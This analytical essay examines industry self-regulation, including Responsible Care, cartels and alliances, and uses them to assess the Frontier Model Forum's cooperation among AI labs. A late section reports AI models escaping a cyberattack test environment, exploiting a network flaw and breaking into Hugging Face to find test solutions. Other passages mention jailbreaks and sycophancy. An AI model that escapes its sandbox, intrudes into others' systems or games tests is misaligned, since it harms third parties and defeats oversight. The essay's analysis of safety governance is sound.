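In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required continuing reductions but let each firm decide how large. Firms also assessed their own progress.

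King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme changed what firms did. The association held thousands of meetings and other forums a year, where members discussed problems and negotiated solutions, and it relied on embarrassment to get lagging firms to improve. But it didn't require outside inspections and had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme is therefore a reasonable test of what frequent contact achieves without penalties.

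King and Lenox estimated each plant's expected emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then compared the estimate with the emissions the plant had reported. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. About 130 of the roughly 1,500 firms belonged to the programme in 1990, but they owned about a third of the plants because most of them were large.

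Members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. After 1990, the annual rate at which firms cut their total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 points among members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, but that estimate is not very informative because it depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They are more confident that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it.

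A polluting firm has good reasons to join a self-regulation programme. Lenox (2004) discusses two of the resulting problems in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. In adverse selection, firms with poor records join to share the group's good name. In moral hazard, firms make less effort once membership protects them from criticism. An AI company with weak safeguards could similarly join a respected safety body to make it harder for outsiders to distinguish it from more careful rivals.

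Other explanations are more favourable to the programme. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. Campaigners may also have turned their attention to firms outside the programme, in which case the programme could have reduced pollution without improving its own members' performance. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed the long-run improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

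Departures did not change the makeup of Responsible Care's membership much either. King and Lenox found little difference between the firms that left and those that stayed, whereas at SEMATECH the least satisfied firms probably left first. Clean firms did not leave Responsible Care to avoid being associated with dirty ones. With no penalties and little outside scrutiny, few members had a strong reason to leave. A safety body may therefore keep all its members because it asks very little of them.

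### Separating the programme from the firms that joined it

Firms chose whether to join, which could have distorted these results in either direction. The programme would look worse than it was if firms joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted advice, and better than it was if they joined to get credit for cuts they were already about to make.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this partly by using information about a firm's other plants. If regulators in New Jersey press a company to clean up its plant there, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper because the company already has to make some of the improvements. Its membership would also cover a plant it owns in Louisiana, where the New Jersey regulators have no direct influence. If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute less than similar plants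 owned by non-members, the programme is a likely reason.

Members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. The average plant cut its pollution by 4% a year, so joining cancelled out about three and a half years of reductions at that rate.

This method works only if the pressure in New Jersey has no other effect on the plant in Louisiana. If the company moved its dirtiest production there in response, the method would wrongly attribute the displaced pollution to the programme. If the company copied cleaner methods from one plant to the other, the method would wrongly attribute the improvement to the programme. The size of the increase is also uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found an increase in pollution per employee in only some calculations.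 There is good evidence that the early programme did not reduce pollution, but weaker evidence that it increased pollution.

The early programme may have done better at preventing accidents than at cutting pollution. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants owned by members, depending on how they account for which firms chose to join. One reason may be that an explosion can wreck a firm's own plant and kill its own workers, so each member benefits from following its peers' advice on avoiding one. Routine emissions mostly harm other people, so cutting them is closer to a costly commitment. Delaying a profitable AI model is more like cutting emissions in this respect.

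### Adding outside auditors

By 2002 the association had announced major changes. Terry Yosie, replying for the industry, told the Duke Chronicle that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. The programme needed updating. Laws and regulations by then covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. From 2005 members also had to have accredited outside firms audit their headquarters and plants, and to renew their certificates every three years.

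Two studies compared plants inside and outside the programme before and after this change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents. The table shows their results alongside those for the programme's early years.

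| Study | Sample | Period | Measure | Result for members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants | 1987–1996 | Toxicity-weighted emissions | Improved more slowly, or no differently |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants | 1988–2001 | Toxicity-weighted pollution | 15.9% higher |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants | 1996–2010 | Change in emissions after certification | No discernible effect |
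| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants | 1996–2010 | Change in accidents after certification | No significant effect |

Certification may have had an effect that went undetected, because emissions vary a lot from year to year and accidents are rare. But the lack of a discernible effect is disappointing, since many people had blamed the programme's weakness on the absence of outside checks.

The result may be explained by what the auditors checked. According to the draft by Vidovic and colleagues, the standard required a firm to show that it had a system for setting environmental goals, reviewing them and making progress, but set no limit on emissions. A firm with good paperwork and fairly high emissions could therefore pass. The same could happen under the White House accord, whose signatories promised to hire an external auditor. If the auditor confirms that a lab has a procedure for testing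 dangerous models, outsiders still won't know whether the lab would hold back a model that failed.

King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The research may well have influenced the programme's rules, but the two studies of certification don't show that members' conduct improved as a result.

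Responsible Care still exists. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that hazardous air pollution has fallen by 6% since 2017. Without figures for comparable non-members, it is impossible to tell how much of that fall the programme caused.

King and Lenox suggest that penalties may have to come from informed outsiders, as they partly did for the nuclear institute. Trade associations are badly placed to impose penalties themselves, partly because competition law often limits how far rivals can punish each other for breaking a collective agreement.

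### When familiar partners drop their safeguards

Partners in ordinary business alliances choose their own safeguards. A common one is shared ownership, in which they set up a joint company or one buys shares in the other. Each then has money at stake in the venture, and often a board seat from which it can watch its partner.

Gulati's *Does Familiarity Breed Trust* (1995) examined alliances that firms in several industries formed between 1970 and 1989. Firms that had allied with each other before were less likely to use shared ownership in their next alliance. Gulati took this to mean that trust had built up between them and partly replaced formal control.

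Selection is a problem here too, because firms whose first alliance goes badly are less likely to form a second. Partners may also learn to write better contracts, which would reduce their need for shared ownership even if their trust hadn't grown. Gulati studied which safeguards the partners chose, so his results can't show whether they were right to relax them.

This replacement might be harmful for AI companies. A delegate who has known her counterpart for years may accept a summary of a test instead of asking for the full results. If the rival's leadership then decides to cheat, her lab will take longer to find out, which makes cheating more tempting. Members of a safety body could therefore trust each other more but have less reason to keep their promises.

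Trust between firms doesn't seem to grow steadily. In *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?*, Gulati and Sytch (2008) studied two large US car makers and their suppliers, looking at the history between the firms and between the people who dealt with each other. They found a period of ambivalence early in the relationship. If rival AI developers follow the same pattern, a survey in a safety body's second year could find little trust even if a good deal would develop later. Car makers and their suppliers need each other's business, though, so the pattern may not carry over to competing labs.

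### How a group of five can split

Trust between some members can also weaken the group as a whole. *Divisive Faultlines and the Unplanned Dissolutions of Multipartner Alliances* (Heidl, Steensma and Phelps, 2014) followed 59 multi-firm alliances. An alliance was more likely to break up sooner than planned if some partners had strong earlier ties to each other but weak ties to the rest.

A hypothetical safety body with five labs, A to E, has ten pairs of labs. If A, B and C have all worked with each other for ten years and the other seven pairs have no shared history, the average pair has three years of history. The average would also be three years if every pair had worked together for three years, but then there would be no inner circle like A, B and C. Heidl and colleagues measured how unevenly earlier ties were distributed, which distinguishes the two cases.

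The split might begin with something minor, even if all five labs joined in good faith. Lab A is a week late in reporting a flaw, and B and C assume it has a good reason because they have seen A make up for lapses before. When D is a week late the next month, A, B and C suspect it is hiding something. D and E notice the double standard and start to share less. A, B and C take this as confirmation of their suspicions and begin to send their most sensitive warnings only to each other. D and E now get very little from their membership, so they leave.

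Averages can therefore mislead anyone assessing a shared body. A survey might find fairly high average trust across the ten pairs, and the average might even rise in the months before D and E leave, because A, B and C have grown closer.

This complicates the advice from laboratory experiments, in which groups coordinated better when they started small and slowly added informed newcomers. Starting small can also easily create an inner circle. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found their standards authority together, so firms that join later will face three members who have already worked out how to deal with each other. The founders could reduce this risk by giving newcomers important work with each founder early, and by sending every warning to all members at the same time.

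Alliances that mixed firms from the centre of the industry's network with firms from its edges suffered less from such divisions. Heidl and colleagues suggest that high-status firms can mediate disputes, and that partners in these alliances would lose more from a break-up. A high-status AI lab could play the same role if it is willing to mediate, but this would work less well if the smaller members suspect it of running the inner circle.

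The earlier ties were not assigned at random, so they may not have affected whether partnerships broke up. Firms might bring in unfamiliar partners when they attempt something new and risky, and such projects would often fail anyway. An unplanned ending also does not prove that a partner cheated.

Research on teams of people suggests that such divisions can exist without doing much damage. Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues combined 168 studies in *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* and found no direct link between potential divisions and team performance. The harm depended on whether the divisions became active, meaning that members started to see themselves as separate camps. A safety body with an inner circle could therefore work well for years, until a dispute over one lab's launch leads members to take sides.

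### How long cartels last

Cheating is easier to see in cartels than in any of these alliances. A cartel is a group of competing sellers who agree to keep prices high, often by limiting how much each of them sells. Any member can make more money by secretly undercutting the others, as in the prisoner's dilemma. When the authorities take a cartel to court, its notes and letters often become evidence, so researchers can read what the members said about each other at the time.

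Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed many studies of cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though few were close to that average. Many broke up within a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and some survived for decades.

A new agreement between rivals may therefore be most likely to fail early. Surviving the first year would be encouraging, but it would not necessarily mean that the agreement had grown stronger. Some cartels are probably much better organised than others from the start, and a safety body that survives its first year may simply have been well organised from the start too.

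Cheating ended some cartels, but Levenstein and Suslow concluded that two other problems were more serious. One was entry by new firms, which could take the cartel's customers because they weren't bound by its agreement. The other was the difficulty of renegotiating the agreement when costs or demand changed. Members who had accepted their shares would demand larger ones after they had grown, and this bargaining often led to price wars. Cartels lasted longer if their organisation was flexible enough to deal with such changes.

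AI developers face both problems. A new company with a capable model could win customers while the members of a safety body wait for test results. The members' positions also change quickly. A lab that accepted a six-week delay when it led the field may want different terms once it has fallen behind, and the next model may need a much longer delay. A shared body probably needs an agreed way to revise its promises at least as much as it needs a way to detect cheating.

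Levenstein and Suslow's later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), used statistics on modern international cartels to see which were most likely to end. Cartels were less likely to break up if they had planned how to compensate members when demand shifted, and more likely to collapse if members retaliated against suspected cheats. The second finding is not clear evidence against the grim trigger, because cartels with serious problems have more reason to retaliate, so the collapses may not have been caused by the retaliation. Changes in how much individual firms valued the future also affected how long cartels lasted, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

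These statistics cover only the cartels that researchers know about. Most of the modern ones are on record because the authorities caught them or a member confessed, so the best-hidden cartels are missing. Cartels that fell apart within weeks probably left few traces. The true average lifespan could therefore be higher or lower than five years. Many of the recorded cartels ended because the authorities intervened, and nobody knows how long they would otherwise have lasted.

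Cartels are also hard to compare with safety agreements because they differ in ways that have opposite effects. A cartel's members profit quickly, like the sellers in laboratory experiments, which should make their agreement easier to keep than a promise to delay a product. But a modern cartel has to hide, so it can't publish its rules, hire a well-known auditor or sue a member that breaks the agreement. A safety body can do at least the first two, and if it does, it need not be more fragile than a cartel.

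### The sugar refiners' weekly meetings

The Sugar Institute was a trade association of companies that refined nearly all the cane sugar in the United States. It operated from 1928 until 1936, when the Supreme Court ruled against it. Its weekly meetings were unusually well documented for a cartel, and David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied detailed notes of them for *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001).

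The Institute's members agreed to do business in the same way and to announce their terms openly. Secret discounts became easier to spot because they were no longer hidden among dozens of different arrangements for delivery, storage and payment. This helped to raise prices, even though the Institute left each refiner free to choose its own prices and output.

Members spent much of their meetings deciding what the rules meant. No agreement could cover every situation, so they had to settle whether a new practice was acceptable and adapt the rules when it wasn't clear. A refiner planning something unusual could explain it so that rivals didn't mistake it for cheating. When someone suspected cheating, members used the meetings to work out whether it had happened.

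Some refiners cheated anyway, but the others retaliated only in limited ways. In the simplest theory of repeated games, the threat of severe punishment prevents cheating, so nobody ever has to carry it out. The refiners, however, kept cooperating despite repeated breaches. Genesove and Mullin therefore see their findings as evidence that theories of collusion give too little weight to communication.

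In an AI safety body that worked like the Sugar Institute, a lab that wanted to replace six weeks of testing with four weeks and twice the staff would propose the change before launch, and the members would accept or reject it. Without a meeting, rivals would learn of the shorter testing from the release date and assume the lab had cheated. False alarms can end cooperation just as real breaches do, so clearing up a few misunderstandings could matter a good deal.

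The refiners could cooperate without becoming less selfish. Their meetings made promises clearer and breaches easier to identify, and the prospect of higher profits gave them a reason to keep those promises. A safety body can copy the clear rules, for example by having every lab report the same tests in the same format, but it would need another incentive to replace the profits.

The Sugar Institute is a single case, and its members sold a nearly identical product. Refiners could fairly easily tell whether a rival had discounted its sugar, but AI labs have a much harder time telling whether a rival has tested a new model properly.

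### Friends who manage competing hotels

In *Friendships among Competitors in the Sydney Hotel Industry* (2000), Paul Ingram and Peter Roberts asked the managers of about 40 hotels which competitors were their friends, and compared the answers with each hotel's yield, or revenue per available room.

Hotels earned considerably more if their managers were friends with competitors, and more still if those competitors were also friends with each other. Ingram and Roberts argue that a close network lets managers compare what different friends tell them and makes it easier for the group to restrain a member that behaves badly. Friendships were also more common between managers who competed with each other than between those who didn't.

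Friendship may not have caused all of the extra revenue. For example, managers of successful hotels may have found it easier to make friends. But the pattern fits the example of the five labs, because a hotel benefited when its manager's friends formed one connected group. A safety body would probably do better with moderate ties between all its members than with a few very close ones.

The managers' friendships could raise revenue in ways that helped or hurt guests. A full hotel could send a guest to a friend's hotel, which helped the guest and both managers. Friends could also avoid undercutting each other's prices, which meant guests paid more. The revenue figures can't show how much came from each practice.

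Shared safety bodies have the same problem. Meeting often, explaining their plans and watching each other for breaches helps rivals keep a promise to test their models, but these habits also helped the sugar refiners raise prices. A joint delay is especially hard to judge, because it gives the labs time to make a new model safer but also lets them keep selling their old ones with less competition.

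If the labs really wanted time for testing, they should be able to show outsiders what they tested during the delay and what they changed as a result. They should also have no need to discuss prices or customers in the same meetings. An independent observer could check this, and would be useful even if every delegate were honest, because friends who meet every month can drift from testing to prices or customers without noticing.

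## What the AI industry's own bodies have done since 2016

AI companies were meeting in joint bodies long before the agreements of 2026. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and it grew to about a hundred members by admitting universities, campaign groups and news organisations as well as companies. Most of these members didn't build advanced models, so the Partnership was better suited to discussing good practice than to exchanging secrets. Baidu, the first Chinese company to join, left in 2020 and reportedly blamed the cost. Access Now, a digital rights group, left the same year and complained that the Partnership had not changed the attitude of its member companies.

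When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, they said they supported the Partnership's work, according to AIwire (2023). But the Forum is much narrower than the Partnership. It admits only companies that develop or deploy the most capable models and concentrates on severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### Who belongs to the Forum

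Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024. No member had left by June 2026, when the Forum's executive director listed all six in testimony to Congress (Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). SEMATECH, by comparison, lost three of its 14 founding members within six years.

The capability test is fairly generous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model widely deployed for at least 12 months, so a company can be several months behind the leader and still qualify. xAI, which signed the White House accord, could probably pass this test but is not a member.

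Applicants must also meet several safety conditions listed on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page. They must publish their guidelines for assessing risks, support outside research, and show that they have a review process that may lead them to delay or suspend a model's deployment. Of the Forum's rules, this last condition comes closest to requiring a costly commitment. But a company only has to show that a delay is possible, so it could meet the condition without ever having delayed a model.

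These conditions should make it harder for a careless company to join just to benefit from the group's reputation, which may have been a problem for the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. However, the page lists no penalty for a member that stops meeting the conditions, and a lack of penalties also weakened Responsible Care.

Members must promise to take part in the Forum's workshops and to fund its safety work for at least three years. If this rule applied from the start, the founders' first term ended in July 2026, and Amazon and Meta's runs until May 2027. Members may therefore have stayed so far more because of this commitment than because they value the Forum.

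### Who represents the members

The Forum has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for trade associations, but it has a policy against lobbying. Chris Meserole runs the Forum, and a board with one representative from each member oversees him. He previously led work on AI at the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, who are fairly senior but not chief executives. Four work in policy or public affairs, one is Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, and one is a director at Amazon's cloud business. Judging by their titles, none of them decides when to release a model. By contrast, chief executives attend the nuclear institute's yearly meeting themselves.

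More senior people spoke for the companies at the launch. The Frontier Model Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole* page quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on the importance of the new body. Their support may help a delegate win an argument at work, but they can endorse the Forum without attending it.

The founders also planned to involve outsiders. The founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised an advisory board within months, and an earlier version of *Our mission* said that leaders from across the AI field would sit on it. The September 2026 version doesn't mention a board. Independent advisers could have confirmed whether members were sharing anything useful, without making the details public.

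Members' fees fund the Forum. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or an average of $500,000 per member. These sums are tiny for the companies. The Forum's total revenue for 2025 was less than 0.004% of what Anthropic raised in its stock market launch.

The four founders also joined philanthropists in funding a separate $12 million AI Safety Fund. Its first two rounds gave about $9 million to 23 recipients. One grant helped pay for a 322-question test of whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses. Such tests also benefit companies that didn't pay for them, so they are a small but real contribution to a public good.

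### Permission to share

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced AI. The Forum spent about a year preparing it, working with the companies' experts and lawyers on what they could exchange and how to protect it legally.

The companies had started with information that was easier to share because they had already published it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the forum had arranged briefings on lessons from members' publications, including Anthropic's work on jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. This approach fits Askell and colleagues' advice to open up in small steps.

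The agreement covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share details of who is behind an attack and how it works.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or acting autonomously.

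The last category is the most commercially sensitive, because information about what a model can do may help a rival build a better one. If members behave like the managers in Nanchang, they will be least open about this category.

The Forum has described the rules for an exchange but not the full procedure. Suppose that a team at one lab discovers a jailbreak that makes its model write malicious code. On the Forum's account, the exchange would go roughly like this:

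1. The lab checks that the jailbreak falls into one of the three categories.
2. It sends the details through a private channel that the Forum maintains.
3. Teams at other member companies that work on the same kind of problem receive them.
4. Those teams use the details only for permitted purposes, such as testing whether the same jailbreak works on their own model and improving its defences.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine such purposes, all related to safety or security. They include planning for incidents, designing evaluations and training a model to correct known safety problems. None of the nine covers making a product more capable.

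This restriction could make labs more willing to share, but it would be hard to enforce, because a researcher who reads how a rival's model learned to attack computer networks cannot forget it when she returns to her other work. The Forum has not explained who decides whether to share something, whether every member receives every report, how quickly reports go out, or what happens to a member that misuses one.

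The agreement is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says it "enables signatories to share" information, and none of the Forum's published accounts mentions a duty to do so. A lab that finds a serious flaw in its model and tells nobody has probably not broken the agreement. The agreement therefore makes sharing easier for companies that already want to do it, but puts little pressure on the others.

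Competition law restricts what rivals can tell each other, and export rules restrict what they can send abroad. In his testimony, Meserole asked the government to clarify what both allow and when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to a government agency. The Frontier Model Forum adds that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report to a regulator, and it recommends keeping sharing separate from regulatory reporting.

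That recommendation is reasonable for early warnings and minor failures, which companies might otherwise keep to themselves. But as with the airlines' confidential data programme, the people who could penalise a careless company may learn nothing from the exchange. A lab that doesn't want to share a result can also blame uncertainty about competition law, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it is sincere.

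### What outsiders can check

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had successfully shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May the Forum said sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it didn't describe any.

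None of the three examples is clearly a dangerous capability that a lab found in its own unreleased model. Members may have shared such findings confidentially, but the examples fit the pattern from Nanchang.

| The Forum's claim | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| All six members signed the agreement | Meserole repeated this to Congress, but the Forum's list of publications does not include the text |
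| Members have shared information in all three categories | Very little, although OpenAI has confirmed that it takes part in an effort to detect the copying of models |
| Sharing made members' models safer | Nothing, because the Forum gives no cases or figures |
| More than $10 million went to safety research | A good deal, because the Forum has announced grants and some of the resulting tests are available to researchers |
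| Members have developed common methods | A good deal, because anyone can read them |

Meserole argued in his testimony that channels like this one should favour useful signals over volume. Counting every report would indeed reward members for sending trivial ones. But the Forum could publish how many serious reports each member had sent and received, under code names if necessary. This would show whether one or two members were sending most of them.

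The shared methods are the easiest part of the record to assess. By 10 September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. A May 2025 brief describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities should lead a developer to consider more tests or stronger safeguards.

A scale for rating jailbreaks followed in November 2026. Assessors score each jailbreak from zero to three for how much capability it adds, how widely that capability applies, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to discover. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the first score also limits the overall rating. A jailbreak that gets a model to overwhelm a website with traffic adds little capability, for example, because criminals can already buy that service. A jailbreak scores three for added capability if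 it gives an attacker roughly what the model could do without safeguards.

The scale could help rivals settle disputes. If one lab dismisses a jailbreak in its model as minor and another considers it dangerous, they can work out which of the four scores they disagree on. The sugar refiners' standard terms served a similar purpose. But the Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and its announcement doesn't require labs to fix or report a jailbreak with a high rating.

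The Frontier Model Forum's announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, quotes staff from every member except Meta. Meta's absence might reflect a disagreement, or its press office may just have missed the deadline.

### Catching companies that copy models

The best-documented use of the Forum's channel is to detect attempts to copy its members' models, which threaten their revenue. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported on 6 April 2026 that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum for this purpose.

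The copying works by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. This is often much cheaper than building an equally good model from scratch. Companies routinely distil their own models, but the dispute is about outsiders who collect answers on a large scale in breach of a company's terms. Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its model Claude.

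The report relied on unnamed sources, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, according to the full story in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. One source said US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation cost American labs billions of dollars a year in profit.

This doesn't necessarily show that the labs trust each other, because sharing information can also serve their own interests. Suppose that Anthropic notices a group of accounts harvesting Claude's answers and tells OpenAI how to recognise them. Anthropic reveals a little about its customers and detection methods, but it makes it harder for the same people to copy ChatGPT. A cheap imitation of ChatGPT would compete with Claude too, so Anthropic has little reason to withhold the information.

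In the earlier game, this means the temptation to cheat is no longer greater than the reward for cooperating. Even two labs that deeply distrusted each other could cooperate on these terms, as long as each expected the other to keep the information confidential. The effort is therefore evidence that the channel works and that the labs trust each other with some sensitive details, but not that either would give up a commercial advantage for the other.

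A better argument for a safety motive is that copying spreads a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress this, and he is probably right. If a copied model will explain how to attack a water company's computers, the developer of the original model has contributed to the danger. Stopping the copying would then serve the public as well as the labs.

Both motives lead to the same behaviour here, so we can't tell from the effort which matters more. How the labs treated the developers they accuse might be better evidence. A lab would have some reason to warn DeepSeek about a dangerous flaw in one of its models if it worried mainly about missing safeguards, but not if it worried mainly about lost sales. This test is imperfect, because politics or export rules might prevent a sincere warning.

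The US government has emphasised the commercial side. When a strong new model from Moonshot caused alarm in Washington in July 2026, the treasury secretary and the president's science adviser both called distillation "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. This suggests that the labs will get more political support for this kind of cooperation than for agreeing to slow down, though it doesn't establish the labs' own motives.

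Even so, the sharing was limited. People familiar with the effort told Bloomberg that the companies were unsure what competition law allowed. Their caution is understandable, since large firms that jointly shut out a cheaper rival can look like a cartel. Sharing a jailbreak carries less legal risk because it doesn't exclude anyone from the market. If three labs hesitate to cooperate when they all stand to gain, they will probably be even slower to discuss a delay that could cost each of them money.

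The report also named only three of the six members, the same three that now plan a separate standards authority. If those three share their most valuable information mainly with each other, the Forum could develop the kind of inner circle that broke up other alliances. Nothing in the report shows that the three kept information from Amazon, Meta or Microsoft.

### Testing a rival's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have also cooperated directly. In the summer of 2025 each lab ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and in August they published the results. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that the models were already publicly available. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for problems including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), attempts at self-preservation and helping people misuse them.

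SQ Magazine reports that both labs found worrying behaviour in some models, especially sycophancy and help with misuse. In an interview about the exercise, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said such collaboration was increasingly important as AI entered a "consequential" stage, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

The labs took a modest risk. Each let its closest competitor look for faults in its products and publish the results, which could have driven customers away. But both faced the same risk, and neither exposed an unreleased model. The exercise also ended before OpenAI launched GPT-5 and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.1, so the findings concerned models the labs were about to replace.

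The tests could support cooperation even if they didn't make the labs friendlier. A lab that can examine a rival's model is more likely to discover that the rival exaggerated the model's safety. But tests of released models come too late to enforce a promise about testing before release. To enforce one, each lab would need access to the other's unreleased models, which would also give it an early look at a competitor's upcoming models.

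At about the same time, Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over alleged breaches of its terms of service, SQ Magazine reported. The two labs still published their safety results during this commercial dispute, which can be read as encouraging.

A less hopeful reading is that the joint tests did nothing to prevent the dispute. The labs had also finished most or all of the testing by then, so going ahead meant little more than publishing reports they had already prepared. A lab that had started to depend on a rival's cooperation for its safety tests would be worse off if that rival could cut off its access after an unrelated argument. Any permanent arrangement should therefore separate access for safety testing from commercial access, so that a dispute about one doesn't end the other.

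### The breach at Hugging Face

The Forum faced a much harder challenge in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had made them less likely to refuse. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

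According to OpenAI's explanation, summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in network software, gained further privileges, and reached a computer with an internet connection. They then concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test they were taking.

Other labs clearly could have used this information, since any of them might have been running similar tests, perhaps with the same network software. The incident also closely fits the March 2025 agreement, which includes cyberattacks and model autonomy among the capabilities of concern and incident planning among the nine permitted uses. But reporting it would have meant admitting an embarrassing failure and revealing what an unreleased model could do, so a lab acting purely out of self-interest would have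 been tempted to delay.

The Forum's public record doesn't show whether OpenAI or any other member used the channel. The Forum released two briefs in July, on testing models in several languages and on AI agents that use biological tools, but nothing on its list of publications up to 10 September mentions the breach. This is weak evidence either way, because a confidential warning would not appear there and OpenAI's staff could also have phoned their counterparts directly.

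The most important question is whether other labs heard about the breach before the public did. Once it was in the news, a warning through the Forum required no candour, though it could still add technical detail. The Forum could answer this question without revealing secrets by publishing the number of days between the discovery of a serious incident and the first alert to members. It could do the same for near misses, which its May brief says are better suited to voluntary sharing than to formal reports. If agents at any lab had tried to escape from a test before July, other members would have benefited from knowing.

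### How the Forum scores on the conditions for socialisation

The Forum has some of the features that socialisation theory favours, but outsiders can't tell whether it has others.

| Condition | What is public | Does the Forum meet it? | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small size | Six companies, with one board member each | Yes for persuasion, but it offers only a small audience for approval and disapproval | The size of most working groups |
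| Stable membership | Two companies joined in 2024, and none had left by June 2026 | Yes | Whether the founders have renewed their three-year commitments |
| Frequent contact | A working group on biological risks held "bi-monthly" meetings | Partly | How often the board and other groups meet |
| Insulation from outside pressure | Exchanges are private and the Forum does not lobby, but most board members work in policy or public affairs | Partly | What instructions delegates receive from their employers |
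| Low turnover of delegates | At least three of the board members listed in 2025 still had similar jobs at the same companies in November 2026 | Unclear | Who attends, and how long they stay |

The working group on biological risks probably comes closest to Checkel's conditions. It brings the companies' staff together with outside specialists, who have less reason to defend any company's product, and its subject is new and technical. But even how often it meets is unclear, because "bi-monthly" can mean twice a month or every two months.

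The group's meetings helped produce the brief on biosafety thresholds, so delegates can evidently agree on when a model needs more scrutiny. Their agreement fits the theory's prediction that persuasion works better on technical questions than on release dates, but it doesn't show that anyone was persuaded. Members had to publish safety guidelines before joining, and their views may already have been similar.

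The board looks less promising. A public affairs executive is more likely than a researcher to arrive with a position to defend, and her job is partly to make her company look good. She may still be a useful delegate if the chief executive listens to her. The Forum also hasn't disclosed how much influence board members have over releases.

### What the members have given up

The Forum's public record shows its members making only the smallest of the possible sacrifices that Askell and colleagues list: some money and staff time. According to the Forum, members have also revealed some weaknesses to each other. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic let each other publish such weaknesses.

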